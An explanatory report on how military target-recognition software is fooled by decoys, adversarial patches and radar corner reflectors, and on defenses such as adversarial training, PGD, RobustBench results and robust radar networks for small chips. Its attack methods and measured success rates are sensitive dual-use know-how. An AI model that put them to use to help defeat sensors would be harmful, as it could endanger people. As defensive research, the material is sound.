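# Defending military AI against deception: robust training, sensor fusion and red teaming

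## How military recognition systems are deceived

Automatic target recognition (ATR) is software that finds and identifies military objects, such as tanks, ships and aircraft, in sensor data. Armed forces want it because their drones, satellites and ground stations collect more imagery than people can look through. Over the past decade, most research has moved to neural networks. A training program shows the network labelled examples and adjusts its internal numbers, called weights, until its answers match the labels.

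An enemy can try to fool military recognition software with decoys, camouflage, printed patterns or false radio signals. To defend against this, engineers train networks on images altered to fool them, compare what different sensors record, flag inputs that look odd, and have friendly teams attack a system before an enemy does. How much these defenses help depends on where the enemy interferes and how much the enemy knows about the system.

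### From sensor to weapon

*Operational Feasibility of Adversarial Attacks Against Artificial Intelligence* (Zhang, Hartnett and colleagues, 2022), written for the American research organisation RAND, examines how practical it is to hide objects from military AI. In its scenario, the United States searches for a valuable enemy asset with optical cameras, radar and intercepted signals. Software processes each stream, another program combines the results, and people review any reported finds.

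An optical camera records the light a truck reflects, and an infrared camera records the heat it gives off. Radar transmits pulses and records their echoes. Synthetic aperture radar (SAR) combines the echoes it collects along a flight path into an image, and works at night and through smoke. Smooth metal and right angles return strong echoes, so vehicles appear as bright spots.

The image goes to a detector, a program that marks regions likely to hold an object, gives each a confidence score and discards those below a set threshold. A classifier then assigns each remaining region a type, such as truck or missile launcher, though many current detectors do both jobs in one pass. In video, a tracker links detections from successive frames into one path and estimates the object's speed and heading. The result goes to an operator, who reviews it, or to a weapon. Some missiles carry an image-matching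 seeker, which compares the view ahead with a stored library of targets.

An enemy has an opening at almost every step. Paint, netting, dummies and metal reflectors change the scene itself. Radio emitters can add false echoes to a radar receiver, which can conceal an object from people as well as from software. An enemy inside the defender's network could alter the pixels after the camera has recorded them, but Zhang and colleagues set that route aside, since an intruder with such access could also launch more destructive attacks. People are a target too. Enough false targets will occupy the reviewers until they start to ignore the software. (Tampering with the training data is a separate problem.)

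The tracker can make hiding harder. Zhang and colleagues calculate that if a pattern defeated the detector in 99% of frames, software running at 30 frames a second would still identify a moving vehicle once every 3.3 seconds, which they consider enough for a well-designed program to follow it. The estimate is probably optimistic, because neighbouring frames share the same angle and light, so detections and misses are likely to come in runs. A badly designed tracker can also fail. In 2018 an experimental Uber self-driving car killed a pedestrian in Arizona. Its software discarded an object's movement history each time the object's label changed, and the pedestrian's label changed at least six times in the last 5.6 seconds before impact. An enemy who could deliberately make labels change might cause the same loss of history.

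### Decoys and adversarial patterns

A decoy is a false target built to produce the sensor signature of a real one, and it would mislead any observer, human or machine, that relies on that signature. An inflatable tank has a tank's outline, and a metal reflector can be as bright on radar as a truck. An adversarial pattern exploits the way a particular kind of model computes its answer, and it usually doesn't fool a person looking at the same scene. DARPA's *Defending Against Adversarial Artificial Intelligence* (2019) describes the standard example, a visually altered stop sign that a human reads correctly but a model labelled a 45 mph speed limit. A pattern that covers only one area of the scene, such as a sticker or a projection, is called an adversarial patch.

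Both approaches have a military use, but most battlefield examples so far are crude. According to The War Zone's *Russia Covering Aircraft With Tires Is About Confusing Image-Matching Missile Seekers* (2024), Russian forces painted bomber silhouettes on the tarmac at Engels air base as simple decoys. They also laid car tires on the wings of real bombers. Schuyler Moore, then chief technology officer of US Central Command, said that many computer vision models have difficulty recognising an aircraft covered this way. The tires don't fit neatly into either category. They imitate nothing, and laying them out takes no knowledge of anyone's software, yet a person studying the satellite photograph still sees a bomber.

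Adversarial patterns and decoys call for different defenses. A person who checks the image will catch most adversarial patterns but miss a good decoy. Replacing the model may defeat a pattern, because the pattern was designed to fool a model with particular weights, but it won't make a decoy less convincing. A decoy, however, must resemble the real object in every respect the observer examines. General David Allvin, then chief of staff of the US Air Force, said in 2024 that an inflatable F-35 is no longer enough and that a decoy has to mimic a real aircraft's signature and "pattern of life" (the routine activity around it).

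Reifschneider (2026), in *When appearance and motion disagree*, compared digital patches with physical disguise for explosive drone boats approaching a port. Patches digitally added to the hull hid the boat from a shore camera's detector in up to 29% of attempts, but never changed its label from hostile to harmless in 420 attempts. If the boat is instead converted to look like a fishing vessel, the camera reports a fishing vessel and the radar reports a contact in the same place, so an alarm for radar contacts without a camera match does not sound. Reifschneider assumed that the disguise would fool the camera and did not test it, but Houthi forces have used fishing boats as camouflage in confirmed attacks in the Red Sea.

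Similar evidence comes from outside the military. The American standards institute NIST (2025) describes a study in which researchers found 100 adversarial examples among 4,600 web pages that a commercial fraud detector had marked uncertain. The fraudsters had cropped, masked or blurred images without computing anything.

### Why tiny changes add up

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered on purpose so that a model gets it wrong. Sometimes the alteration is too small for a person to notice. The simplest classifier shows how that can happen. A linear classifier multiplies each pixel value x by a weight w, adds up the products and adds a constant b:

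score = w·x + b = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b

Let a positive score mean "tank" and a negative one "no tank". The distance of the score from zero, on the correct side, is the margin. Now let an attacker change every pixel by at most epsilon, the perturbation budget. To lower the score as far as possible, the attacker darkens each pixel that has a positive weight by epsilon and brightens each pixel that has a negative weight by the same amount. Every pixel then takes epsilon × |w| off the score, and no other change within the budget takes off more. The total loss is

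epsilon × (|w₁| + |w₂| + … + |wₙ|).

Suppose the image has 10,000 pixels with brightness between 0 and 1, every weight has a size of 0.01, and epsilon is 0.03, about eight of the 256 brightness levels in an ordinary image file. Changing one pixel by epsilon moves the score by only 0.0003, but changing every pixel in the direction that lowers the score reduces it by 0.03 × 10,000 × 0.01 = 3. A tank's score would fall from 2 to −1, which lowers its probability under the usual logistic formula from 88% to 27%.

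Random noise of the same strength changes the score far less, because the effects of the individual pixel changes mostly cancel. If each pixel goes up or down by 0.03 at random, the score typically shifts by about 0.03 × √(10,000 × 0.01²) = 0.03, a hundredth of the worst case. A system can therefore pass every test with noisy sensors and still have no protection against an attacker who chooses the direction of each change.

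*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) explains that small changes to many pixels can add up to a large change in a model's output. The effect can grow with the number of pixels while the change per pixel stays the same. The paper tests this on a linear model that separates handwritten 3s from 7s. With epsilon, the limit on the change per pixel, set to 0.25, the error rate rose from 1.6% to 99%. That is a large change, but people can still read the digits. Neural networks are not linear, but designers build them from nearly linear parts to make them easier to train. An attacker can therefore treat a network as linear for small changes to one image and use the same method. One such network misclassified 89.4% of the altered digits, with an average confidence of 97.6% in its wrong answers.

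Researchers disagree about whether linearity is the main cause in deep networks. The survey *Physical Adversarial Attacks For Camera-based Smart Systems* (2023) reports three kinds of proposed explanation and no consensus. NIST mentions another possibility, that networks rely on features that do not match human perception. The arithmetic above still holds for linear models.

### What the attacker knows

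An attacker who has a model's weights and the rest of the system's design can use them to calculate a white-box attack. In a black-box attack, the attacker has no access to the model's internals. Some black-box attackers can submit inputs and study the outputs, but an enemy can rarely do that with a missile seeker. A transfer attack is more likely, in which the enemy trains a substitute model, builds the attack against it and hopes that it works on the real one. Gray-box attacks fall in between, for instance when the enemy knows the type of network but not its weights.

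Zhang and colleagues measured how much each piece of knowledge helps an attacker. They trained a small network on CIFAR-10, a public collection of small photographs in ten everyday classes, and attacked it five times by altering the pixels digitally. The network classified 73% of the unaltered images correctly.

| What the attacker had | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|
| Weights, design and training data | 8% |
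| Design and training data | 10% |
| Design only | 15% |
| Training data only | 16% |
| None of these | 18% |

The 73% is the network's clean accuracy, the share of unaltered inputs that it gets right. The figures in the table are robust accuracy, the share that it still gets right under a stated attack and budget. Unlike clean accuracy, which is fixed for a given test set, robust accuracy depends on the attack, and an untested attack may push it lower. The RAND team used a fast, single-step attack, so even the 8% may overstate the network's robustness.

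Secrecy gave this network only ten percentage points of protection. Zhang and colleagues warn that this result comes from a simple model and may not carry over, and the boat experiment supports that caution. Reifschneider hid the boat in 18% to 23% of attempts with white-box patches, but in only 5% to 8% when the patch had to transfer to a different type of network. Each rate is based on fewer than 40 images. The gap between the studies is still plausible, because an attacker who can alter every pixel has far more room for error than one limited to a single square on a hull.

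An attacker may know a model without knowing how it is defended. In an adaptive attack, the attacker knows the defense and designs the attack to defeat it. If a defender blurs every image before classifying it, for example, patterns made of fine detail will stop working, and the defense will look effective until an enemy learns about the blurring and switches to coarse patterns. NIST classifies adaptive attacks as white-box attacks and wants every new defense tested against them, because many published defenses have failed against stronger attacks than the ones their inventors tried.

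### From the image file to the field

A digital attack changes the numbers in an image file, while a physical attack changes an object, for example with a printed pattern, and must still deceive the model when a camera captures that object. Printers cannot reproduce every colour. Distance shrinks the pattern until it fills only a few pixels, the viewing angle distorts it, and sun, shade, fog and motion alter its contrast. The camera's processing then changes the pixel values again. Designers of physical attacks therefore simulate many such conditions while they compute the pattern.

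Woo and Lee (2026), in *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection*, tested the same patches digitally and then on the street. They measured the detector by mean average precision (mAP), a score up to 100% that rewards finding every object without false alarms. In the digital test, an adversarial patch on the car's roof cut mAP from 56% to 6%. A random pattern of the same size cut it to 20%, so much of the drop came simply from covering the roof. The adversarial patch lowered the detector's confidence far more than the random pattern did, with a loss of 73% against 29%.

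The researchers then printed the patches, put them on and around three cars, and filmed from heights of about 40 and 60 metres. In digital tests, strips laid around the car had reduced the detector's confidence by 86%, more than the roof patch had. In the street, the roof patch was more effective, leaving between 20% and 34% of the detector's normal confidence, while the strips left 43% in one run and 75% in another. Light also mattered. In a car park, a roof patch left 21% of the confidence in one shaded run and 75% in one sunlit run. Simulating weather during the design gave mixed results. Woo and Lee stress that it weakened the patches by the confidence measure, but in their digital tests the weather-trained patches lowered mAP further in every placement.

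RAND's trial was less favourable to the attacker. Zhang and colleagues filmed a Jeep from a drone at heights of up to 400 feet. Digital patches had reduced detection to nearly zero, but the printed ones stopped working above roughly 100 feet (30 metres), even though the team had designed them with full knowledge of the models. The two trials do not directly contradict each other, because they used different cameras and detectors, and a detector can lose confidence in a vehicle and still detect it. A patch's effect depends mainly on how many pixels it fills. For surveillance from long distances, Zhang and colleagues estimate that an enemy would need patches at least the size of football fields, which are too large for moving vehicles. That estimate is of little help in judging whether patches would work against a small attack drone that flies within tens of metres of its target.

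Much of the research stops well short of such trials. *Physical Adversarial Camouflage through Gradient Calibration and Regularization* (2025) used printed patterns on 1:24 scale model cars for its physical test. *Structured Adversarial Camouflage via Voronoi Diagrams* (2026), on patterns for clothing, expressly makes no claim of physical stealth because it did not test printing, colour or the way fabric deforms. Bad conditions can also help the attacker. In Reifschneider's simulations, severe glare and spray raised the success of hull patches by up to 22 percentage points.

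The usual way to deceive radar is with a corner reflector rather than paint or print. It consists of three metal plates at right angles, which send a radar pulse back towards its source. A reflector one foot wide can return as strong an echo as a 500-square-metre target. When Zhang and colleagues added simulated reflectors on top of vehicles in SAR images, a detector's mAP fell from 57% to 32%, but reflectors at random places in the scene had no effect. Direction also matters, because a reflector works only over a limited range of angles and the enemy may not know where the radar will pass.

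Earlier studies assumed that the attacker knew the radar's viewing angle. *SAIPAS* (Lemeire, Law and colleagues, 2025) dropped that assumption and searched for reflector arrangements that work across a range of angles. In simulation, with four reflectors and full knowledge of the model, the attack reached a fooling rate of 69.1%. Radar images are hard for people to read, so a human reviewer is less likely to notice this attack than a painted pattern, and the attacker has less need to be subtle. Lemeire and colleagues know of no published attack on SAR recognition that anyone has validated in flight. This fits a warning from DARPA's *SABER*, a program to test military AI, that researchers usually try such attacks under "relatively pristine control" compared with a battlefield.

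## Adversarial training and what it costs

Ordinary training uses only unaltered images, so it doesn't teach a network to ignore the small, coordinated changes that an attacker adds. In adversarial training, the training program alters each batch of images to fool the current network, then adjusts the weights so that the network labels the altered images correctly. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) describes this as the most widely studied family of defenses. Adversarial training takes several times as much computing as ordinary training, and the resulting network usually makes more mistakes on unaltered images.

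### The min-max objective

The loss L is a number that grows as the network's answer gets further from the correct label. Ordinary training looks for the weights, written θ, that make the average loss as small as possible. Adversarial training looks for the weights that make the average worst-case loss as small as possible:

minimize over θ: average over images x and labels y of [ maximum over δ of L(f_θ(x + δ), y) ]

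Here f_θ(x + δ) is the network's output for the altered image, and δ can be any change within the perturbation budget. Most researchers limit how much any single pixel value can change, which is called an L∞ ("L-infinity") limit. The usual budget is 8/255 for CIFAR-10 and 4/255 for ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 categories. The attacker solves the maximization inside the brackets, and the defender solves the minimization outside them.

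For a linear classifier, the attacker's problem has an exact solution, so adversarial training amounts to requiring a margin larger than the most an attacker can subtract from the score. Training can meet this requirement partly by shrinking the weights, which often means losing many small weights that each helped a little. For a large network, finding the exact maximum takes far too long, so training programs approximate it. The network's robustness is therefore unproven, and a stronger attack may find a change that the training attack missed.

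### Projected gradient descent

The standard approximation is projected gradient descent (PGD), which searches for a damaging change in small steps:

1. Add a random change within the budget to every pixel value.
2. Run the network on the altered image and compute the loss.
3. Compute the gradient, which shows for each pixel value whether raising it would raise or lower the loss.
4. Move every value by a fixed step, alpha, in the direction that raises the loss.
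5. If a value has now moved more than epsilon from the original, pull it back to the limit. This is the "projection".

The program repeats steps 2 to 5 a set number of times. As a formula, with δₜ for the change after step t:

δₜ = project( δₜ₋₁ + alpha × sign(gradient of L at x + δₜ₋₁) )

Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, used ten steps with a step size (alpha) of 2/255 and a maximum change per pixel (epsilon) of 8/255. A pixel with an original value of 100 on the 0–255 scale can therefore end anywhere from 92 to 108. If the random start puts it at 103 and the gradient points towards brightening, it moves to 105, then 107, then 109, which the projection cuts to 108. By then the other pixels have changed too, and the gradient may point the other way, so the next step could take it back to 106. A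 linear model would need only one step, because its gradient is the same everywhere.

The training program then adjusts the weights using the attacked image and its original label, as it would with an ordinary example. It has to run the attack again for each batch, because a change that fooled the model before the weights were updated may not be the worst one afterward.

### Counting the computation

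For each image, ordinary training needs one forward pass, which runs the image through the network, and one backward pass, which computes the gradients. Adversarial training with a ten-step attack adds ten more of each, for a total of eleven.

The increase is a little smaller when measured in arithmetic operations, because computing a gradient for the image alone takes fewer operations than computing one for all the weights. Bartoldson and colleagues count a forward pass as one unit, a backward pass for the image as one, and a backward pass for the weights as two. Ordinary training then takes 3 units per image, and basic ten-step adversarial training takes 10 × 2 + 3 = 23, nearly eight times as many. The version they used also compares the network's outputs on the clean and attacked images, which brings the total to 27 units, nine times the ordinary amount.

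Developers save computation by using fewer attack steps in training, but the model may end up less robust. *A Light Recipe to Train Robust Vision Transformers* (2022) used a fast one-step attack on ImageNet, and its largest network reached a robust accuracy of 43.78%, below that of a smaller one. The same design reached 47.60% with two steps. The leading ImageNet models commonly use three.

Once training ends, an adversarially trained network runs as fast as an ordinary one of the same size. But the most robust networks tend to be large, which is a problem for a drone or missile with a small processor. Bartoldson and colleagues trained a network with 79 million weights that beat the previous record holder, which had 267 million, using the same amount of training computation. They estimate that halving a network's size while keeping its robustness adds only about 10% to the training computation.

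### Robust accuracy on public benchmarks

Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues maintain *RobustBench*, a public ranking of robust image classifiers. They test each model with AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks that needs no tuning. In a large study they cite, AutoAttack was stronger than almost all of the researchers' original evaluations. The ranking normally excludes defenses that add randomness or hide their gradients, since these often make an attack harder to compute without making the model more robust.

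| Benchmark and budget | Model | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Ordinary training | 94.78% | 0.00% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Early adversarial training (2018) | 87.14% | 44.04% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Top of the ranking (2024) | 93.68% | 73.71% |
| ImageNet, 4/255 | Ordinary training | 76.52% | 0.00% |
| ImageNet, 4/255 | Early adversarial training (2019) | 62.56% | 29.22% |
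| ImageNet, 4/255 | Top of the ranking | 78.62% | 59.68% |

Adversarial training makes models much more robust than ordinary training does, and the improvement has survived years of attacks. In late 2020, four other published defenses on RobustBench's CIFAR-10 list scored below 2% accuracy under attack. But the best ImageNet model still gets four images in ten wrong when an attacker can shift each pixel value by 4 levels out of 255. None of these figures comes from radar images.

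*When Adversarial Training Meets Vision Transformers* (2022) reported a previous record of 38.14% robust accuracy on ImageNet and raised it by half a point. A model published in February 2023 reached 59.56%, and the best model since has added 0.12 points. Bunzel notes that the newest model on RobustBench dates from 2024. It is unclear from the ranking whether the method has stalled or researchers have stopped submitting models.

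Bunzel's own ImageNet figures are slightly higher. He lists a top robust accuracy of 62.12% for a network that uses MeanSparse, a method for adjusting a network after training. Croce and colleagues credit the same network with 58.92% and rank it third. Both sources give it a clean accuracy of 78.80%, so the difference must lie in the attack. Bunzel relies on AutoAttack alone, while Croce and colleagues want the lowest robust accuracy that anyone has demonstrated, including with adaptive attacks. A stronger attack than AutoAttack probably explains the gap, and the MeanSparse entry for CIFAR-10 differs in the same direction, at 75.28% against 73.10%. (The captions on Bunzel's ImageNet charts give ranges of 26–64% for robust accuracy and 50–84% for clean accuracy. His tables put the top robust score at 62.12% and clean accuracy between about 53% and 81%.)

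### The loss of clean accuracy

Papers on robust models seldom report how well the same network would have done with ordinary training. Bunzel filled this gap for 184 of the 186 models he studied, using published scores for the same architecture (the layout of the network's layers) or a closely related one.

On ImageNet, where Bunzel found an exact match for all 30 models, adversarial training reduced clean accuracy by an average of 8.5 percentage points. The largest loss was 20.5 points, and one model gained 0.4. The average loss was 7.6 points on CIFAR-10 and 17.5 points on CIFAR-100, which has a hundred categories instead of ten. The true loss on ImageNet is probably somewhat higher, because he took some of the ordinary scores from older training recipes that developers have since improved. Against the best ordinary ImageNet model of any design, which scores 91%, the average gap was 17.9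 points, but that model learned from far more data than most of the robust ones.

Whether adversarial training is worthwhile depends on how often the enemy attacks. Bunzel's ImageNet models averaged 46.7% robust accuracy, while an ordinary network scores about zero under the same attack. If the ordinary network is 8.5 points more accurate on unaltered images, the robust one makes fewer mistakes overall only when attackers have altered more than about 15% of the images, since 8.5 / (8.5 + 46.7) = 0.154. This rough estimate treats all mistakes as equally serious and assumes that the attacker has the model's weights. An enemy will concentrate on the targets that matter most, which favours the robust network. But most enemies won't have the weights, so the ordinary network would score above zero under attack.

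### Why robust networks lose accuracy

One explanation is that the trade-off comes from the data itself. Tsipras and colleagues (2019), whose analysis Bunzel cites, argued that ordinary networks gain accuracy from many weak clues that an attacker can reverse. Suppose a vehicle's outline indicates the correct label 95% of the time, and 10,000 weak clues each lean towards the correct label by 0.03 on average, with a standard deviation of 1. Averaging the weak clues cuts the standard deviation to 0.01, so the average indicates the correct label 99.9% of the time. An attacker who shifts every weak clue by 0.06 moves the average equally far to the wrong side, which reduces accuracy to 0.1%. A robust network has to rely on the outline, which limits its accuracy to 95%.

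A second explanation is that robust networks need more data and more weights than they usually get. The CIFAR-10 record holder trained on 500 million samples, nearly all synthetic, and its clean accuracy came within about a point of the ordinary network in the table. The gap to the best ordinary models is wider, since they reach 99.5%. In robotics, *Revisiting the Adversarial Robustness-Accuracy Tradeoff in Robot Learning* (2022) found that larger networks lost less accuracy under adversarial training, and it suggests that still larger ones might close the gap. But the most accurate networks in its tests were ordinary ones of modest size.

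The training images may also be part of the problem. If a change within the budget makes a horse look like something else, the image keeps the label "horse" and the network learns a mistake. Bartoldson and colleagues report preliminary evidence that training attacks produce such images.

These explanations are compatible, and it isn't yet clear from the evidence how much each contributes. Developers can choose how much clean accuracy to give up for robustness. The TRADES method, which Bartoldson and colleagues used, adds the ordinary loss on the clean image to a penalty for any difference between the outputs on the clean and attacked images. The penalty is multiplied by a constant, and a larger constant increases robustness but lowers clean accuracy. Developers can also combine a robust network with an ordinary one. One such pair, MixedNUTS, has the highest clean accuracy on RobustBench's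 ImageNet list, 81.48%, with a robust accuracy of 58.50%, but the defender has to run two large networks.

### Scaling laws and the human ceiling

Bartoldson and colleagues asked whether more computation alone would solve the CIFAR-10 problem. They trained networks with between 6 million and 316 million weights on up to 100 million synthetic images, and fitted the results to a scaling law, a formula that predicts performance from the size of the network and its training set:

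loss = A/N^α + B/D^β + E

N is the number of weights, D is the number of training images, and the other letters are constants. As N and D grow, the first two terms shrink towards zero and the loss approaches E. Poorer synthetic images raise E, but even with perfect ones it corresponds to a robust accuracy of about 90%. The researchers estimate that human performance is also about 90%, and that reaching it would take 10³⁰ operations, or some 3,000 years on 25,000 of the leading AI chips of the time. This estimate is a long extrapolation, because it involves roughly a billion times the computation of their largest runs and they studied only one family of networks.

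Part of the limit on measured robustness comes from flawed test images. Three members of the research team looked at the 2,629 attacked images that had fooled their best network. They labelled about 64% of them correctly, and did much better on the unaltered versions. If people labelled all the other test images correctly, average human accuracy would be 90.46%. The team, with GPT-4 as a fourth judge, classed 727 of the images as invalid because the attack had blurred the object beyond recognition or turned it into a convincing picture of something else. Without the invalid images, the network's robust accuracy rises from 73.71% to 79.49%, and the human estimate rises to 96.46%. That leaves a gap of about 17 points, but the human estimate is weak because it relies on three people from the team that built the network.

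A network can be robust within the perturbation budget and still classify images differently from people. Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, used an image generator to make 1,008 pictures on which two robust ImageNet models confidently disagreed. The categories included military planes, container ships and garbage trucks. Sixty people then chose between the two labels. The majority choice of the other participants predicted a person's choice at least 85% of the time, while each of the four models predicted it about half the time.

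The average had to be 50% because the two models always gave opposite answers, so exactly one of them matched the person. The experiment does show that none of the four was consistently closer to people than the others. A fairer comparison uses 17 other robust models that had no role in making the images. These models agreed with individual participants 67% of the time, while participants agreed with each other 81% of the time.

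Collecting more ordinary data does not seem to be a substitute for adversarial training. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues, 2025) tested 36 vision models trained on between 1.2 million and 22 billion images. The attacks needed no access to the model and included colour shifts, semi-transparent shapes laid over the picture, and artistic renderings of the object. The share of successful attacks fell by 3.2 percentage points with each tenfold increase in data, and by 13.4 points with each tenfold increase in model size.

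Larger models usually train on more data, so the researchers also separated the two effects. The benefit of data then shrank to about half a point per tenfold increase, or only two points across the whole range, while the benefit of size barely changed. Curation also mattered. The most robust model trained on 142 million selected images and did slightly better than models trained on about 155 times as much data. The study did not include gradient-based attacks, so its trends may not hold against an enemy who can compute them.

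### Changes outside the budget

The main limit of adversarial training is that its objective maximizes the loss only over changes inside the budget, so it doesn't directly train the network to resist any others. For example, a linear model with a margin just wide enough for a change of 4/255 fails at 8/255.

Measuring the budget differently has a similar effect. An L2 limit caps the square root of the sum of all the squared changes, so an attacker can use the whole budget on a few pixels. On CIFAR-10 the usual L2 budget is 0.5, enough to move one colour value by half its full range, or about 16 times what the 8/255 limit allows. A network that resisted every change within the L∞ limit would be certain to resist L2 changes only up to a length of 8/255, or 0.031. In practice its protection may reach further, but the training objective doesn't guarantee it.

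Rotations and patches fall further outside the ImageNet limit of 4 brightness levels. Rotating an image by a few degrees moves every edge, so pixels beside an edge can change from dark to bright. A patch leaves most of the image unchanged but can turn the pixels it covers from black to white, a change more than 60 times the limit. An enemy who paints a vehicle has no reason to stay within that limit, and a pattern faint enough to do so would be unlikely to survive printing and distance.

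Adversarial training can even make a network less accurate in fog. Croce and colleagues tested four networks on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images with heavy artificial fog. The ordinary network classified 74.4% correctly, while three adversarially trained ones scored between 22.0% and 38.8%. They also report that adversarial training helps on average across the full set of image corruptions, which includes noise and blur. One explanation is that it teaches a network to ignore fine detail and rely on broad contrasts of light and dark, which fog washes out. A drone crew operating in fog could therefore be worse off with the adversarially trained model, even if the enemy does nothing.

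Developers can add other attacks to the training mix, but this only partly protects against attacks they leave out. Zimmerli and colleagues retrained three networks on ImageNet photographs, half of which had coloured geometric shapes laid over them. The networks could then handle shapes of other kinds, sizes and rotations, and one came close to human accuracy on them, but all three networks failed when the shapes had colours that were not in the training images.

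## Adversarial training for radar target recognition

Adversarial training on photographs usually assumes an attacker who can slightly change every pixel value. An enemy who wants to hide a tank from SAR can't alter the pixels directly, so he has to change the radar echoes, for example by fixing metal reflectors to the tank. Adversarial training helps against such an enemy only if the training images include changes similar to those real reflectors cause.

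### How reflectors change a radar image

Engineers can treat the echo from a vehicle as the sum of echoes from separate scatterers, such as corners, edges and cylinders. A widely used formula, the attributed scattering center model, describes each scatterer with seven numbers. They are its strength, two position coordinates, length, orientation, and two values for how its echo varies with radar frequency and viewing angle.

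The processing that turns radar echoes into an image is linear, so the image of a tank with a reflector beside it is roughly the image of the tank plus the image of the reflector. Researchers can therefore add a simulated reflector to a real radar image without flying a new mission, although the result leaves out pulses that bounce between the reflector and the tank. A reflector appears as a bright spot with fainter streaks around it, whereas the pixel-by-pixel changes that PGD produces rarely look like anything an enemy could build.

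Labelled radar images are also scarce. Flights are expensive, armed forces keep many of their images secret, and an enemy's newest vehicles may not be available to record. A network trained on few images can more easily learn their accidental features.

### The MSTAR vehicle images

Most public research on SAR recognition uses MSTAR (Moving and Stationary Target Acquisition and Recognition), a dataset that DARPA and the US Air Force Research Laboratory produced in the 1990s. An airborne radar with a resolution of one foot recorded ten types of vehicle, including tanks, armoured carriers, a truck and a bulldozer, from all sides. Researchers normally train on 2,747 images taken at a downward angle of 17 degrees and test on 2,425 taken at 15 degrees. Ordinary networks classify 96% to 98% of the test images correctly.

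Those scores come from unusually easy conditions. *Robust SAR ATR on MSTAR with Deep Learning Models* (Camus, Le Barbu and Monteux, 2022) points out that the training and test images show the same vehicles in the same configuration, at the same places and from almost the same directions. For two vehicle types, MSTAR also includes other examples with different equipment. When the researchers trained a network on one T-72 tank and tested it on another, its accuracy on T-72s fell from 93.4% to 71.6%. For the BMP-2, an infantry fighting vehicle, it fell from 80.5% to 67.7%.

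Adversarial training typically lowers clean accuracy on MSTAR by one or two percentage points, far less than the 22 points lost by switching to another tank of the same type. Tests on MSTAR can't show whether the loss from adversarial training would also grow in the field.

### Training on added scatterers

In an early study, *Learning Robust Representations for Automatic Target Recognition*, Goodwin, Brown and colleagues (2018) altered the received radar signal during training, before the software formed the image. Their network distinguished four simulated shapes, such as cones and cylinders. Accuracy fell from 89.6% to 87.1%. The smallest change that fooled the network grew from 2.01% to 2.13% of the image's overall strength, a gain about as large as the variation between runs.

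In *Scattering Model Guided Adversarial Examples for SAR Target Recognition*, Peng, Peng and colleagues (2022) trained on artificial scatterers instead. Their attack program places a few of them on or near the vehicle and adjusts their strength, position and shape to increase the network's loss. When the program had full access to the network, one scatterer fooled it 53.7% of the time and three fooled it 87.2% of the time, averaged over eight networks.

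To test a defense, the team trained a small radar network called AConvNet with three such scatterers added to every training image. They trained a second copy on PGD adversarial examples with a perturbation budget of 4/255, and compared both with a normally trained copy.

| Test images | Ordinary training | Trained on scatterers | Trained on PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 98.1% | 97.4% | 96.5% |
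| One added scatterer | 39.6% | 80.8% | 39.3% |
| Two added scatterers | 17.6% | 62.5% | 19.3% |
| Three added scatterers | 8.1% | 46.3% | 10.9% |
| PGD | 41.9% | 13.4% | 86.5% |

Both defenses reduced clean accuracy slightly, but each protected only against the attack used in its training. PGD training left the network almost as vulnerable to scatterers as before, and scatterer training made it much more vulnerable to PGD. The vulnerability to PGD matters less in the field, where an enemy can rarely alter pixels. The accuracies under attack may be slightly too high, since they appear to come from 1,000 images that all eight networks had classified correctly before the attack.

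Even the scatterer-trained network got more than half the images wrong when the attack used three scatterers. One likely reason is that the team saved time by training it against a weaker attack. That attack made one attempt of 20 steps per image, while the test attack made 100 attempts of up to 90 steps. The trained network's average confidence in its wrong answers was still 80.7%, compared with 91.0% for the ordinary network.

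The training also assumed that no added scatterer would be brighter than the brightest point on the vehicle, but real reflectors can be. In a smaller test on undefended networks, raising the limit by 1.5 decibels, or about 40% more power, increased the success rate of a single scatterer from 45.6% to 79.3%. Many SAR programs rescale each image to its brightest point, so a strong reflector dims everything else. Peng and colleagues did not report how the scatterer-trained network performed against brighter reflectors.

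In other ways the simulated attacker had more freedom than a real one. The program could put scatterers in the vehicle's radar shadow, the area the vehicle hides from the radar. Lemeire and colleagues object that this may be physically impossible, because a shadow reflects no signal.

A network can learn to resist two kinds of attack if it trains on both. *FACTUAL* (Wang, Ye and colleagues, 2024), from the University of Southern California and the US Army Research Laboratory, trained a network on PGD and on an attack that places scatterers only on the vehicle itself. The network first learned to represent clean and attacked images of the same vehicle type in similar ways, then learned to name the type. It scored 99.7% on clean images and 94.4% across the two attacks, compared with 44.5% for an ordinary network. Against PGD alone it scored 89.6%. The test used only the attack types the network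 had seen in training, so it does not show how the network would handle a new one.

### Robust networks on small chips

A radar satellite or drone may have to classify images on board, with little power and memory. *ARMOR* (Wickramasinghe, Ye and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to shrink adversarially trained SAR networks for field-programmable gate arrays (FPGAs), chips with reconfigurable circuits.

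Their program starts with a PGD-trained network and estimates how much time or memory the chip would save without each channel, a group of weights that computes one feature. It removes the channel with the best ratio of savings to estimated importance, then attacks the network again to measure its robust accuracy. It stops when robust accuracy has fallen by more than a twentieth of its original value. A short round of further adversarial training follows, and finally the program stores the weights with 8 bits each instead of 32. On MSTAR, with a budget of 8/255, the results were:

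| Network | Size before and after | Clean accuracy before and after | Robust accuracy before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 228 MB, 12.5 MB | 92.3%, 92.4% | 75.4%, 73.1% |
| Attn-CNN | 1.96 MB, 0.54 MB | 97.6%, 97.5% | 75.7%, 73.8% |
| Two-Stream | 1.01 MB, 0.18 MB | 94.8%, 94.1% | 83.8%, 82.5% |

The smaller networks are also faster. On a chip comparable to the FPGAs used in spacecraft, Attn-CNN's time per image fell from 17.4 to 3.3 milliseconds. That version's robustness fell more, to 70.8%.

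The headline speed-up of up to 68 times over a server processor comes from comparing a compressed network on a large FPGA with an uncompressed one on the processor. With the same compressed network on both, the FPGA was 4 to 10 times faster than the processor. It ranged from about as fast as a graphics chip to 2.4 times faster, and used between a fifth and half as much energy as the graphics chip.

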